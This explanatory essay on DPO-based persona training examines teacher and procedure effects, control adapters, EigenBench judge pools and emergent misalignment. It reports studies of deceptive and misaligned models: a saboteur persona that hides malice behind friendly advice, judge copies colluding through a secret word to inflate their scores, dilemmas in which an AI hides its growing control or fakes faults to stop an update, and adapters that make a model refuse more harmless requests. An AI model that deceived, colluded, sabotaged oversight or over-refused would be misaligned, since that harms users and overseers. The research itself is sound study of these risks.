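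A more basic limit is that the teacher's own idea of the trait does not cancel out. If GLM 4.5 Air apologises more when it plays a humorous character, because it treats self-deprecation as part of humour, the extra apologies appear only in the chosen responses. The contrasting instruction is also open to interpretation. A teacher told to be humourless may write curtly, and the student then learns to be less curt as well as funnier. Another teacher might do neither, so a teacher effect can survive this design.

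The table gives the ideal apology rate for a student that starts at 0.20.

| Pairs | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher (0.5) chosen, student (0.2) rejected | 0.50 | 0.80 | above 0.999 |
| Teacher on both sides, 0.5 under each instruction | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Teacher on both sides, 0.6 in character and 0.4 in contrast | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.999 |

The last row shows that when *β* is small, even a modest difference in how the teacher responds to two instructions leads, at the optimum, to a student that nearly always apologises.

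### What holds real training back

Trained personas do not behave like the right-hand column, because training never gets near the optimum. The ratio *T*/*S* for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its words. If the teacher is 10% more likely than the student to choose each of 200 words, *T*/*S* is about 190 million, and no realistic dataset could be used to estimate ratios that large accurately. Developers also stop training early. The developers of the character-dialogue model kept the checkpoint from step 150, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a single pass through the data.

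Stopping early limits how much the model changes but does not filter out the teacher's habits. At the first step, the DPO gradient is proportional to the average difference between the gradient that raises the chosen response's likelihood and the one that raises the rejected response's. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, point out that any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected responses therefore affects this first update. They were teaching a model facts, with reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed mainly in style. Ordinary DPO did not improve accuracy. When they reversed the labels on these style-only pairs and weighted them so that the style gradients cancelled at the start of training, accuracy rose.

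A persona developer could adapt this by adding pairs in which the student's plain answer is chosen and the teacher's answer without the constitution is rejected. At the first training step, the student's contributions would cancel, leaving only the difference between the teacher's answers with and without the constitution. They would cancel only near the start of training.

Maiya's team added a penalty for drifting from the reference model, but it restrains both requested and unrequested changes. A low-rank adapter also limits what the student can learn, but it may favour the wrong things, because the same few added weights have to serve every prompt and an author's habit that recurs in thousands of pairs is easy to store.

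The likelihood term keeps the chosen response from becoming less probable. Under DPO alone, both responses can lose probability even as the chosen one gains relative to the rejected one, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes DPO's frequent failure to make the chosen response more probable to the dominant influence of the rejected one. The likelihood term, which Maiya's team gave a coefficient of 0.1, doesn't compare the chosen response with the rejected one, so what the two share doesn't cancel out.

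In the two-answer example, with *β* and the coefficient both at 0.1 and no drift penalty, the added term lowers the ideal apology rate for mixed pairs from almost 1 to 0.63 and raises it for teacher-written pairs from 0.20 to 0.48. This removes most of the advantage of having one author. The effect on long responses could be much smaller, depending on whether the developer divides the term by length, but a pipeline that switches to teacher-written pairs and keeps this term still trains the model partly to imitate the teacher.

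Some changes do not follow the ratio. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one model write both sides of pairs about mathematics problems and varied which side was correct. Swapping the sides inverts *T*/*S*, so the formula predicts opposite effects. Yet the student improved slightly whether correct answers were chosen over incorrect ones or the reverse. Across all four combinations, its score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Lee and colleagues credit the quality of the reasoning. Gains this small could partly be noise, but a change that appears whichever side is chosen looks like a procedure effect.

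### Training on the student's own answers

One way to avoid overshooting the teacher is to generate new rejected responses from the student as it changes. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their experiments the two methods gave nearly identical benchmark scores. The student still acquires the teacher's habit of apologizing, but the training pressure fades as it approaches the teacher's rate, 0.5 in the example.

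On-policy distillation doesn't use preference pairs. A teacher scores the student's own responses word by word, as in Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, though the teacher can also be a different model. The gap between the two models' probabilities is often measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [π(*y*)/*T*(*y*)] over the student's responses. This is zero only when the student matches the teacher, so with an outside teacher the ideal apology rate is again 0.5. The developer needs the teacher's word probabilities, so a teacher that returns only text cannot be used.

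In self-distillation, the version that Dhoot and colleagues used, the target is the student's own behaviour under the constitution. If the constitution does not affect how often the student apologises, the rate stays at 0.2. If the constitution raises the rate to 0.3, the target is 0.3. In that second case, DPO with *β* = 0.1 on pairs that the same student wrote with and without the constitution would have a target of 0.98.

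The *Index SLM Technical Report* compares DPO on refusals written by people with DPO on refusals written by the model being trained. The developers first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses to unsafe requests and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The human text had a low probability under the model, and training on it inflated the refusal rate and damaged other abilities. When the model was trained on refusals it had written itself under a system prompt, it learned to refuse without these side effects.

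Self-distillation can still have side effects, as when Dhoot and colleagues' agents developed an unrequested preference for short-term rewards. It also depends on the student's ability to play the persona. A 4-billion-parameter model with a constitution in its prompt may write training examples with less refined humour than GLM 4.5 Air would.

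## Persona Cartography: a control that was not neutral

For *Persona Cartography* (July 2026), Luke Baines and colleagues had one teacher write both responses in each pair, so habits equally common in both should largely have cancelled out. They also trained a control adapter on a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the traits studied. It should show what the pipeline does when nobody asks for a personality. But the control still changed the students' behaviour, in one test almost as much as an adapter meant to change their personality.

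### Ten adapters and a control

The traits were the Big Five, which psychologists use to summarise how people's personalities differ. They are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trust and concern for others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become distressed).

For each trait, Baines's team trained an amplifier, which raises it, and a suppressor, which lowers it. Each constitution simply describes a model that is high or low on one trait, is not like the opposite, and does not vary on the other four. The team also tried constitutions tailored closely to each trait, but the simple ones worked better. A later project reused the simple texts while training well over a hundred trait adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Its records are in the persona-curvature wiki (2026),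 which Claude compiled from the project's files. One page, *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, describes twelve first-person statements per constitution, two for each of six facets of the trait. The amplifier's and suppressor's texts are mirror images.

The main student was Llama 3.1 8B and the main teacher was GLM 4.5 Air, as in Open Character Training. The team repeated the training on two Qwen3 models and three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, but skipped most of the expensive tests on those.

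The team first tried the original kind of pair, with the student's plain answer as the rejected response. Having the teacher write both responses gave a cleaner change, with less correlation between traits, and helped amplifiers and suppressors move a trait in opposite directions. The DPO formula predicts this. When the student writes the rejected responses, the amplifier and the suppressor both learn the general difference between GLM 4.5 Air and Llama, which moves them in the same direction.

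In Llama, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than any other trait. Multiplying an adapter's weights by a number strengthened, weakened or reversed its effect, depending on the number, and adding two adapters together roughly added their effects.

Some of the adapters also affected safety. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, even though the constitution defines agreeableness as including compliance. The definition also includes altruism, which may matter more here. Raising agreeableness made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) less successful, but it also made Llama refuse more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness as well kept the protection with few extra refusals.

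### What the control adapter changed

One of the team's tests came from *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), in which Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders gave models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer. A judge model scored the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. Over eight turns, Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

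Baines's team repeated the eight-turn version. The neuroticism amplifier made Gemma more frustrated and the suppressor made it less so, as intended. The control adapter also changed Gemma's frustration, and the team concedes that its control pipeline "isn't completely neutral".

We can infer little about the cause from this result, because Gemma's frustration is easy to change. Soligo and colleagues reduced the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% with only 280 preference pairs. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used four methods to train Gemma 3 27B to respond to repeated rejection as it would to an ordinary prompt. One method nearly eliminated the distress, but the other three raised it above the untrained model's level.

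Even training with no emotional aim can have a large effect. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a model and several fine-tuned versions of it continued the same conversations. The model without fine-tuning misbehaved in 64.7% of replies. An adapter trained on neutral narration lowered that rate by 16.3 percentage points, and one trained on calm narration plus a review step lowered it by 18.5 points. Every adapter also reduced judged frustration. Without the neutral adapter for comparison, a reader would have credited the whole improvement to calmness.

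The more striking result in *Persona Cartography* comes from a test of how often Llama 3.1 8B apologises when a user wrongly says it has made a mistake. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

Suppose, for illustration, that the untrained model apologises in 40 of 100 such conversations, the agreeableness amplifier in 60 and the control in 58. The amplifier adds 20 apologies compared with the untrained model but only 2 compared with the control. If the control had instead apologised in 22 conversations, the amplifier would add 38 compared with the control. A claim that agreeableness makes a model sycophantic therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The safety results above have the same weakness wherever they use the untrained model as the baseline.

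Subtracting the control also removes more than the effect of the pipeline, because the two constitutions contain much the same instructions. The agreeableness constitution includes instructions not to vary on four traits, and the control's constitution includes instructions not to vary on five. Subtraction is a reasonable way to isolate agreeableness, but it does not show what the pipeline would do with a constitution that has no content.

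### What "do not vary" asks for

The control's effect could come from the wording of its constitution, from GLM 4.5 Air's habits or from the training stages. Baines's team suspects that the constitution makes the model respond in a way that changes the traits, but does not rule out another part of the pipeline.

"Do not vary" is ambiguous. It could mean "stay as you are", "be average" or "stay steady under pressure". Without information about how the student behaves, the teacher cannot write answers that preserve that behavior. It can only write answers that are unremarkable by its own standards, so a supposedly neutral instruction can bring those standards into the training data. For example, if GLM 4.5 Air is normally calmer than Gemma, an answer that is ordinary for GLM 4.5 Air may still be unusually calm for Gemma.

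The rejected responses matter just as much. An amplifier can use the opposite end of its trait as the contrast, but a control has no opposite. Its developer has to choose some other instruction for the rejected side, and that choice limits what DPO can teach:

| Instruction for the rejected side | What the DPO stage can teach |
| --- | --- |
| The same "do not vary" constitution | Almost nothing on average, since the two sides differ only by chance |
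| No constitution | Whatever "do not vary" changed in the teacher's answers |
| A strong personality | To be blander than that personality |

In the first case, a change in apologies would have to come from the introspection stage, from any likelihood term in the loss, or from chance. In the other two, the constitution could easily have caused it. Anyone who reuses the control should check this instruction before interpreting the results.

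Developers can also make a control without writing a neutral constitution. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft from the persona-curvature project, describes 100 adapters trained on ordinary trait data. For each trait, the project swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of the pairs. The teacher's text stays the same, but the pairs no longer favour the trait consistently. The project found no personality structure in these adapters' weights. Counting apologies from models with these adapters would show how much the pipeline changes how often a model apologises when there is no instruction to stay the same.

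The same project found some evidence that the wording of a neutral constitution matters. *Personality in weight space* ran the introspection stage five times with a constitution that described a helpful, honest assistant with no distinctive personality, using phrases such as "neither warm nor cold". It then compared the five resulting adapters with those for 134 personality adjectives, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weight changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. All five were closest to the adapter for "unemotional".

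This result is less conclusive than it sounds. The similarity to "unemotional" was 0.167, while the average over all the adjectives was 0.118, with a standard deviation of about 0.023. "Unemotional" was therefore 2.2 standard deviations above the average, which is less than the 2.6 or so typically reached by the highest of 134 random draws from a normal distribution. The agreement between the five runs adds little evidence, because they shared a constitution and produced very similar adapters.

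The pattern across all the adjectives is better evidence. After the project removed what the adapters have in common, the neutral adapters' pattern of similarities correlated at 0.86 with that of "unemotional". The student apparently learned "no personality" as a personality with little emotion. A control with that character could well react differently to an unfair complaint.

### Changes that opposite adapters share

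The amplifier and suppressor for a trait use the same teacher and procedure but opposite constitutions. If both change some other disposition in the same direction, the trait is probably not the cause. Comparing the two adapters can therefore reveal some effects of the pipeline without a separate control.

Baines's team found one such case. Without using the Big Five, it derived four patterns of behaviour from 2,500 conversations with Llama: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about uncertain claims). It then trained an amplifier and a suppressor for initiative, and both made the model less cautious about uncertain claims.

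The persona-curvature project's version of the ten Big Five adapters offers more data. The project trained them on Qwen3.5-4B with GLM 4.5 Air writing both sides of the pairs, and left out the introspection stage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated each adapter's answers to 24 prompts from 1 to 7 on each trait. The project expressed each change as a percentage of the room left on the scale, so a fall from 5 to 3 would be −50. For each trait, eight of the ten adapters were meant to change something else. Averaging those eight gives:

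| Judged trait | Average change from the eight other adapters | Number that lowered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | −19.5 | 8 |
| Intellect (the project's counterpart to openness) | −17.1 | 8 |
| Extraversion | −7.3 | 7 |
| Emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) | −1.0 | 4 |
| Agreeableness | −0.9 | 6, with one unchanged |

Every adapter unrelated to conscientiousness lowered it, by an average of about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale, even though each constitution included an instruction to keep all other traits at their normal baseline.

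These figures come from one training run per adapter, and all the comparisons use the same 24 answers from the untrained model. That model scored about 5.6 out of 7 on conscientiousness and intellect, so scores could fall further than they could rise. The judge may also have treated headings and lists as signs of an organised mind and given lower scores when the model spoke more casually in character. GLM 4.5 Air was the teacher for all ten adapters, so its habits could also have contributed to the results.

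The project found that its adapters share a change in manner. It averaged the 134 adapters from the introspection stage and measured how much of each adapter lay along that average. This share was 15% of an adapter's squared length, compared with 1/134, or 0.7%, for 134 unrelated adapters of equal length.

*What the stage-two shared direction does* describes adding this average to the untrained model in increasing amounts. At first the model gave advice in formatted lists, addressed to "you". At the highest strength, 46% of its answers began in the first person, as if the model were in the situation. For example, when asked about breaking a promise to help a friend move, it described a sharp tug in its chest. But a finished persona contains only about a fifth of that amount. At a strength slightly above the normal one, no answers began in character and 92% still had formatting, compared with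 96% before the average was added.

The five neutral adapters also moved in this direction. Their cosine similarity to the average was 0.30, compared with 0.39 for the trait adapters. The project describes this as 78% of the shared direction, which is about 61% in terms of squared length. No outside teacher wrote any of the text for these five runs, so most of this change in manner comes from the procedure. It is still unclear whether the introspection prompts cause it or whether any training on self-written text would. No one has tested whether it makes a model apologise more.

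### A direction in the weights

Baines's team also looked for a shared bias in the weights of its ten trait adapters. It treated each adapter as a long list of numbers, with the untrained model at zero, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The ten adapters and the untrained model make eleven points, which give ten components. In the first four, amplifiers and suppressors lay on opposite sides of the untrained model. The last component cleanly separated the untrained model from all ten adapters, and the team asked whether this was a bias from the pipeline.

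It need not be, because ten unrelated adapters would give the same picture. Suppose all ten have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Along their average direction, each has the coordinate 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the untrained model has 0. The sum of squared deviations from the mean in that direction is

10 × (1/10) − 11 × (√10/11)² = 1/11

The sum is 1 in every other direction within the space the adapters span. The average direction is therefore the last component, and it separates the untrained model from the adapters perfectly even though the adapters have nothing in common. A strong shared bias would make this component larger and move it up the order. In this simple model, it would come first once the adapters' cosine similarity to one another exceeded 0.5. The real adapters are not all at right angles, but amplifiers and suppressors oppose each other, which makes the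 average even smaller.

The control adapter would be a better test, since it was not among the eleven points. It should lie on the same side as the ten trait adapters if the component is a bias from the pipeline, and near zero if the two are unrelated. This test requires only the existing weights, though the random seeds would have to be comparable. In persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*, four adapters trained on identical data with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12.

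The team tried to improve its adapters by shifting them along the last component, but the adapters stopped expressing their traits. In the simple model, the average direction accounts for only a tenth of each adapter's squared length, so removing it should leave most of the trait intact. The real component may contain something the traits depend on, such as a willingness to speak in character at all. The team may also have shifted the adapters too far. Either way, subtracting a direction that all the adapters share is not a safe way to remove a bias.

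### Replacing the teacher

Where GLM 4.5 Air taught every adapter, the comparisons so far can't separate the effects of its tendencies from those of the training procedure. Baines's team also trained adapters using DeepSeek-V3.2, from another Chinese developer, as the teacher, and found that they behaved essentially the same as those taught by GLM 4.5 Air. This direct evidence suggests that the choice of teacher has little effect on the intended traits.

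However, the team tested those adapters only on TRAIT and MMLU. TRAIT is a multiple-choice personality questionnaire (a later section discusses its weaknesses), and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Neither counts unwarranted apologies or measures frustration after repeated rejection. Since nobody counted apologies under the second teacher, we don't know whether the teacher or the procedure caused the control's change in apologies.

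A questionnaire about the intended traits is also unlikely to reveal a teacher's habits, because an adapter trained to be extraverted will probably choose the extraverted answers whichever model wrote its data. Agreement on TRAIT shows that both teachers could follow the constitution, but they could still differ in how they handle a false accusation.

The two teachers may also share a bias, and swapping one for the other would make that bias look like an effect of the procedure. GLM 4.5 Air and DeepSeek-V3.2 are both recent chat models, so they were probably trained on much of the same text and trained to be polite in similar ways. Swapping in a teacher with a known, different bias would be more informative.

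The pipeline limits what swapping the teacher can reveal. The teacher writes both responses in each pair, which already cancels many of its habits, and the student writes the introspection data. In the persona-curvature project, the introspection stage contributed half of the finished adapter's squared length. A small teacher effect here is encouraging for anyone who uses teacher-written pairs, but it is much weaker evidence about the original Open Character Training, where GLM 4.5 Air wrote only the chosen responses.

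The obvious next experiment is to train the control adapter several times with each teacher and count Llama's unwarranted apologies again. If the change disappeared under DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM 4.5 Air would be the likely cause. If it remained, the cause would be the constitution, the procedure or a habit both teachers share.

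## Training one trait and measuring ten others

A developer who trains a model to be sarcastic would check whether it has become sarcastic. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also checked whether such a model had become more loving, sycophantic or malicious. The researchers used eleven versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on a different persona from Open Character Training with GLM 4.5 Air as the teacher, and scored every version on all eleven personas' constitutions.

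The 121 scores form a square matrix. Each row is a constitution used for scoring, each column is a trained model, and each cell is that model's difference in score from untrained Qwen. The diagonal cells show whether training worked, for example whether the sarcasm-trained model scores higher for sarcasm. The other cells in a column show what else changed in that model. A change that runs along a whole row appears in all eleven models, so it probably doesn't come from any single constitution.

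Some changes in untrained traits follow from the wording of the constitutions. Training on the loving constitution lowered the score for goodness (the persona called "flourishing" earlier), and training on the goodness constitution lowered the score for loving. The researchers conclude that the two traits are not closely related. But the loving constitution rules out harshness and judgment, while the goodness constitution states that harsh truths are sometimes necessary, so some conflict was likely whichever model wrote the data.

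### How EigenBench turns judgments into scores

No answer key exists for kindness or sarcasm. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, dealt with this by having a pool of models judge one another. The pool in the side-effects study had fifteen members: the eleven trained models, untrained Qwen, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each row of the matrix is a separate run, which goes as follows:

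1. Two models answer the same moral dilemma, drawn from a set of 200. One dilemma asks whether an AI should hide its growing control over traffic lights from city officials. The two models do not see the constitution.
2. A model from the pool acts as judge. It reads the constitution and comments on each answer without knowing who wrote it, then picks the answer that fits better or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, and a choice that flips with the order counts as a tie.
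3. A statistical model estimates how strong each model is in the eyes of each judge.
4. These strengths become a matrix of trust between the models, which gives the final scores.

The third step uses a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into strengths, extended to allow ties. If one judge sees models *j* and *k* as having strengths *s*ⱼ and *s*ₖ, it prefers *j* with probability

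*s*ⱼ / (*s*ⱼ + *s*ₖ + *λ*√(*s*ⱼ*s*ₖ))

where *λ* is the judge's tendency to declare ties. With strengths of 4 and 1 and *λ* = 1, the judge prefers *j* 57% of the time, prefers *k* 14% of the time and calls a tie in the remaining 29%. The strengths differ from judge to judge because two judges can read the same constitution differently.

In the fourth step, the trust *T*ᵢⱼ is the estimated chance that judge *i* would pick model *j*'s answer as the best in the whole pool. The final scores *t* satisfy

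*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ

so each judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. This is circular, but it has a solution: *t* is an eigenvector of the trust matrix, a list of numbers that stays the same when multiplied by the matrix. Chang and colleagues compare it to a rotating office. Each judge hands over to the model that it thinks answered best, and *t* is the share of time that each model spends in office.

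Here is an invented pool of three models, in which C strongly prefers its own answers:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Judge B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Judge C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Plain average | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| EigenBench score | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Since A and B think little of C's answers, C's opinion counts for a quarter of the total instead of a third.

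Finally, the formula 1500 + 400 log₁₀(*Nt*ⱼ) converts the scores of the *N* models to an Elo-like scale. A lead of 100 points means 1.8 times as much trust.

### When a pool of judges helps

If a single judge is biased toward long answers or its own prose, that bias skews every comparison. Using a pool of judges dilutes any bias that its members don't share. GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge in the original experiments by Maiya's team, but it is not in the pool here.

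However, eleven of the fifteen judges learned from GLM 4.5 Air's prose and may have come to prefer it. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. As the number of colluding copies grew from one to five, their scores rose quickly, while the scores of three honest models hardly changed relative to one another. GLM 4.5 Air's style could work like the secret word without anyone intending it. That would inflate the trained models' lead over untrained Qwen but have less effect on comparisons between trained models.

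The weighting is based on the premise that a model which fits a constitution better is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues think this likely for kindness but doubt it for plain speaking. The premise is even more doubtful for the misaligned constitution, which describes a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The model that scores highest for malice has the most weight in judging malice, and the judgments of a model trained to mislead people may themselves be misleading. The side-effects researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest a plain average for such constitutions, which they could compute from the judgments they already have. Chang and colleagues also compared the judges with seven people and found that models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the people rated only kindness.

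### What training changed

Training raised a model's score on its own constitution by 156 points on average, or about 2.5 times untrained Qwen's share of trust. The individual results vary widely:

| Trained on | Scored on | Change in Elo | Trust relative to untrained Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | +241 | 4.0 times |
| Humour | Humour | +226 | 3.7 times |
| Mathematical | Mathematical | +223 | 3.6 times |
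| Misalignment | Misalignment | +115 | 1.9 times |
| Goodness | Goodness | +15 | 1.1 times |
| Sarcasm | Misalignment | +140 | 2.2 times |
| Misalignment | Sarcasm | +52 | 1.3 times |

Qwen's goodness score barely rose when the model was trained for goodness, and it fell when the model was trained for any of the ten other personas. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's developers having already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, which left the score little room to rise and plenty of room to fall. This explanation is plausible, although every cell in a row is a difference from the same score for Qwen before persona training, so an error in that score would shift the whole row.

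Another experiment also supports this. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models on one trait at a time and measured 23 others. As a control, they trained each model three times on answers meant to express no particular trait. This neutral training made Qwen3.5-9B, a newer relative of the model in the matrix, slightly more willing to help with harmful requests and less caring towards the user. Training on specific traits moved it in the same direction, by three to four times as much on average. Across the 24 traits, this average shift correlated strongly (0.88) with the difference between Qwen and its base version, the model before its developers trained it to be an assistant. Fine-tuning of almost any kind may therefore undo some of a model's assistant training, which would be a procedure effect.

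The same degradation, or some tendency of GLM 4.5 Air, could explain the result in the goodness row. But training does not always make a model's conduct worse. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) describes training models on fifteen values in turn, using parts of existing preference datasets. Training on positive values made the models safer, although every value made them more validating and sycophantic.

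### Sarcasm that scores as malice

The strangest number in the matrix is the +140, where judges found that the sarcasm-trained model fit the misaligned constitution better than the model trained on that constitution did.

This does not make it the more dangerous of the two. The 25-point gap corresponds to only 15% more trust. The misaligned constitution also asks for malice behind "a veneer of friendly engagement", and a judge who sees a single answer will miss well-hidden malice. The misaligned model therefore loses points when it hides its malice well, while sarcasm is easy for the judge to see.

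Some of the judges also seem to have taken irony literally. One dilemma asks whether an AI should fake technical faults to stop an update that would harm privacy. The sarcastic model's answer ridiculed the idea, but the judge classified it as advocating sabotage, partly based on phrases that appeared only in the question. Another sarcastic answer suggested installing a proper fail-safe so that nobody would have to steal money to keep hospital equipment running, and the judge counted this against the model as deflecting responsibility. These few published samples can't show how much of the +140 comes from such mistakes. Human readers could estimate that by checking a random hundred of the judgments.

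Other evidence suggests that the link is partly real. The side-effects researchers also tested three versions of a larger Qwen model that another team had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. All three scored higher than the original for misalignment, as expected, but also for sarcasm, even though nobody had given them a sarcasm constitution. The judging method was the same, though, so the same confusion could have affected these scores.

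*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study at OpenAI, avoids that problem. The researchers searched GPT-4o for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They then strengthened one feature at a time and counted malicious or unethical answers. Unmodified GPT-4o gave none. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature raised the rate to 57%. The next three features, at 43%, 38% and 23%, all concerned sarcasm. The grader put satirical answers in a separate category, which made it less likely to count a joke as malicious.

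GPT-4o apparently associates sarcastic characters with bad ones, most likely because the two often appear together in the text it learned from. If Qwen has the same association, training it on sarcastic answers from any source could make it more malicious, and a bias in GLM 4.5 Air would not be the cause. The association may vary between models, since *Context Awareness* reports that sarcasm training made Llama, but not Qwen, far more vulnerable to later harmful fine-tuning.

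### The same constitution as a prompt

The researchers built a second matrix by putting each constitution in the prompt of untrained Qwen. In this matrix, the link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared. Too little sarcasm is unlikely to be the reason, because the sarcasm prompt was one of the most effective at producing its own trait. So the words of the sarcasm constitution are not enough to make Qwen look malicious on this test.

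The two matrices also differ in other ways. Prompting with the mathematical constitution lowered Qwen's mathematical score by 26 points, whereas training had raised it by 223. Several prompts raised the goodness score, including the misaligned one. When Qwen had instructions to be a saboteur and faced a dilemma about data collected without consent, it wrote briefly about integrity and suggested asking for consent.

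Prompting is therefore a somewhat useful but unreliable guide to the side effects of training. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the side effects of prompting for a trait and those of fine-tuning on it. The correlation was higher, at 0.71, when they instead compared fine-tuning on the same data across two different models. Given the 0.58 correlation, it is unsurprising that some individual links appear under training but not under prompting.

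Two details weaken the comparison in the sarcasm case. The models in each matrix also serve as its judges, so switching from trained to prompted models changed eleven of the fifteen judges as well as the candidates. A fair comparison would use the same judges for both sets, perhaps only Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. Also, Qwen's prompt contained the constitution but not the rest of GLM 4.5 Air's template, which includes the phrase "deep desire to act on the world". Nobody has tested whether sarcasm makes Qwen look more malicious under that template.

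The researchers also combined the two methods. They took the models trained on the loving, sarcastic and misaligned constitutions, gave each of them each of the three constitutions as a prompt, and scored the nine combinations. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variance in scores and the prompt for 21.5%:

| Scored on | Due to training (%) | Due to the prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loving | 95.2 | 4.8 |
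| Sarcasm | 71.2 | 28.8 |
| Misalignment | 42.6 | 57.4 |
| All three | 78.5 | 21.5 |

A loving prompt undid most of the misaligned and sarcastic behaviour, while the loving model stayed loving under any prompt. This is reassuring for safety, as the researchers say, but the percentages describe it poorly because they leave out interactions, where the effect of a prompt depends on the training. Suppose a misaligned model scores 100 with a hostile prompt and 0 with a loving one, and a loving model scores 0 with both. A third of the variance then comes from training, a third from the prompt and a third from the interaction. The published method leaves out the interaction, so it would give an even split between training and prompt.

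The split between model and prompt also depends on which models and prompts go into the experiment. Chang and colleagues gave five prompts to five large commercial and open models and found nearly the opposite split, 79% for the prompt and 21% for the model. Their five models were all polished assistants, which differ from one another much less than a loving model differs from a saboteur. The 78.5% attributed to the model covers everything that training put into it, whether from the constitution, the teacher or the procedure.

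### Scoring the teacher

The easiest missing measurement to add is the teacher's own score. Dhoot and colleagues included it in their risk-aversion experiments, plotting their prompted teachers on the same test as the students. For the sarcasm link, this would mean scoring GLM 4.5 Air with and without the constitution and template in its prompt. Both scores are needed because the teacher and student start from different levels.

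| New measurement, on the misaligned constitution | If the score rises | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 Air, prompted to be sarcastic | The teacher's sarcasm already looks malicious to the judges. | Training added the malice, perhaps through Qwen's own associations. |
| Untrained Qwen with the teacher's full template | The template's wording is enough. | The wording is not enough in Qwen. |
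| Qwen trained on another teacher's sarcasm | The link doesn't depend on GLM 4.5 Air. | GLM 4.5 Air's version of sarcasm is the likely cause. |

The first measurement would help but not settle the matter. DPO can push a student well past its teacher, so slight malice in GLM 4.5 Air's sarcasm could become strong malice in Qwen's. Even if the teacher scored high, Qwen might have scored high with a different teacher too. Only the third measurement tests this, by replacing the teacher, and only it requires new training. Since Maiya's team released the training data, anyone could also score the sarcastic answers that Qwen learned from, although most of them respond to everyday questions, not moral dilemmas.

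It is also unclear which stage of training produced the link. The researchers followed the loving model through its training and found that goodness had already fallen during DPO, before the introspection stage, but they did not do this for sarcasm. They also describe the models inconsistently. According to the main text, the eleven models come from the released adapters, which combine DPO and introspection at rank 64, but the appendix lists a rank of 16 and checkpoints from the end of DPO. If the appendix is right, Qwen had not yet trained on any introspection data when it scored +140, so the introspection stage can't have caused the link.

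Hunter and colleagues did replace the teacher in a test of a broad set of traits. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers that GPT-4.1-mini, Nemotron-120B or Qwen3-8B wrote with no persona in the prompt. For each trait, they compared how the student had changed with how its teacher differed from Llama before this training. The correlation across traits was 0.90 with Qwen as the teacher, 0.71 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 with Nemotron. The Nemotron result was no better than chance.

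This looks like a teacher effect, at least for the first two. But both sides of the comparison subtract the same measurement of untrained Llama, so any error in that measurement raises the correlation. The correlation would also rise if training on any newer model's answers moved Llama towards a profile that newer assistants share. Comparing the students with each other, and the teachers with each other, would remove both problems. If Qwen's student differs from GPT-4.1-mini's student in the same ways that Qwen differs from GPT-4.1-mini, the teacher must be responsible, unless the match comes from chance differences between single training runs.

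## Whether any persona gives the same resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Character training could have welcome side effects, such as resistance to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data from one narrow subject makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. OpenAI later produced the same effect by training models on wrong answers in any one of many subjects, but not by training them on correct answers.

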